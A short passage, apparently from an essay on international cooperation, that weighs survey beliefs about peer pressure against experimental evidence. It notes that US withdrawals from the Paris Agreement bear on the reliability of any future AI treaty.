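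The respondents also had more faith in peer pressure than the experiments justify, with average scores between 63 and 73 for its contribution. They had seen ministers face each other at summits, which no laboratory can reproduce. But the Singapore experiment measured what people did after their peers had judged them, while the survey measured only what respondents believed about peer pressure. Neither measured how governments respond to it.

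Both groups told the OECD that vested interests and the lack of continuity across elections were major institutional obstacles holding countries back. The United States has capable ministries and independent courts, yet it has left the Paris Agreement twice after a change of president. Governments negotiating an AI treaty with the United States would have to plan for the possibility that it might leave that treaty too.
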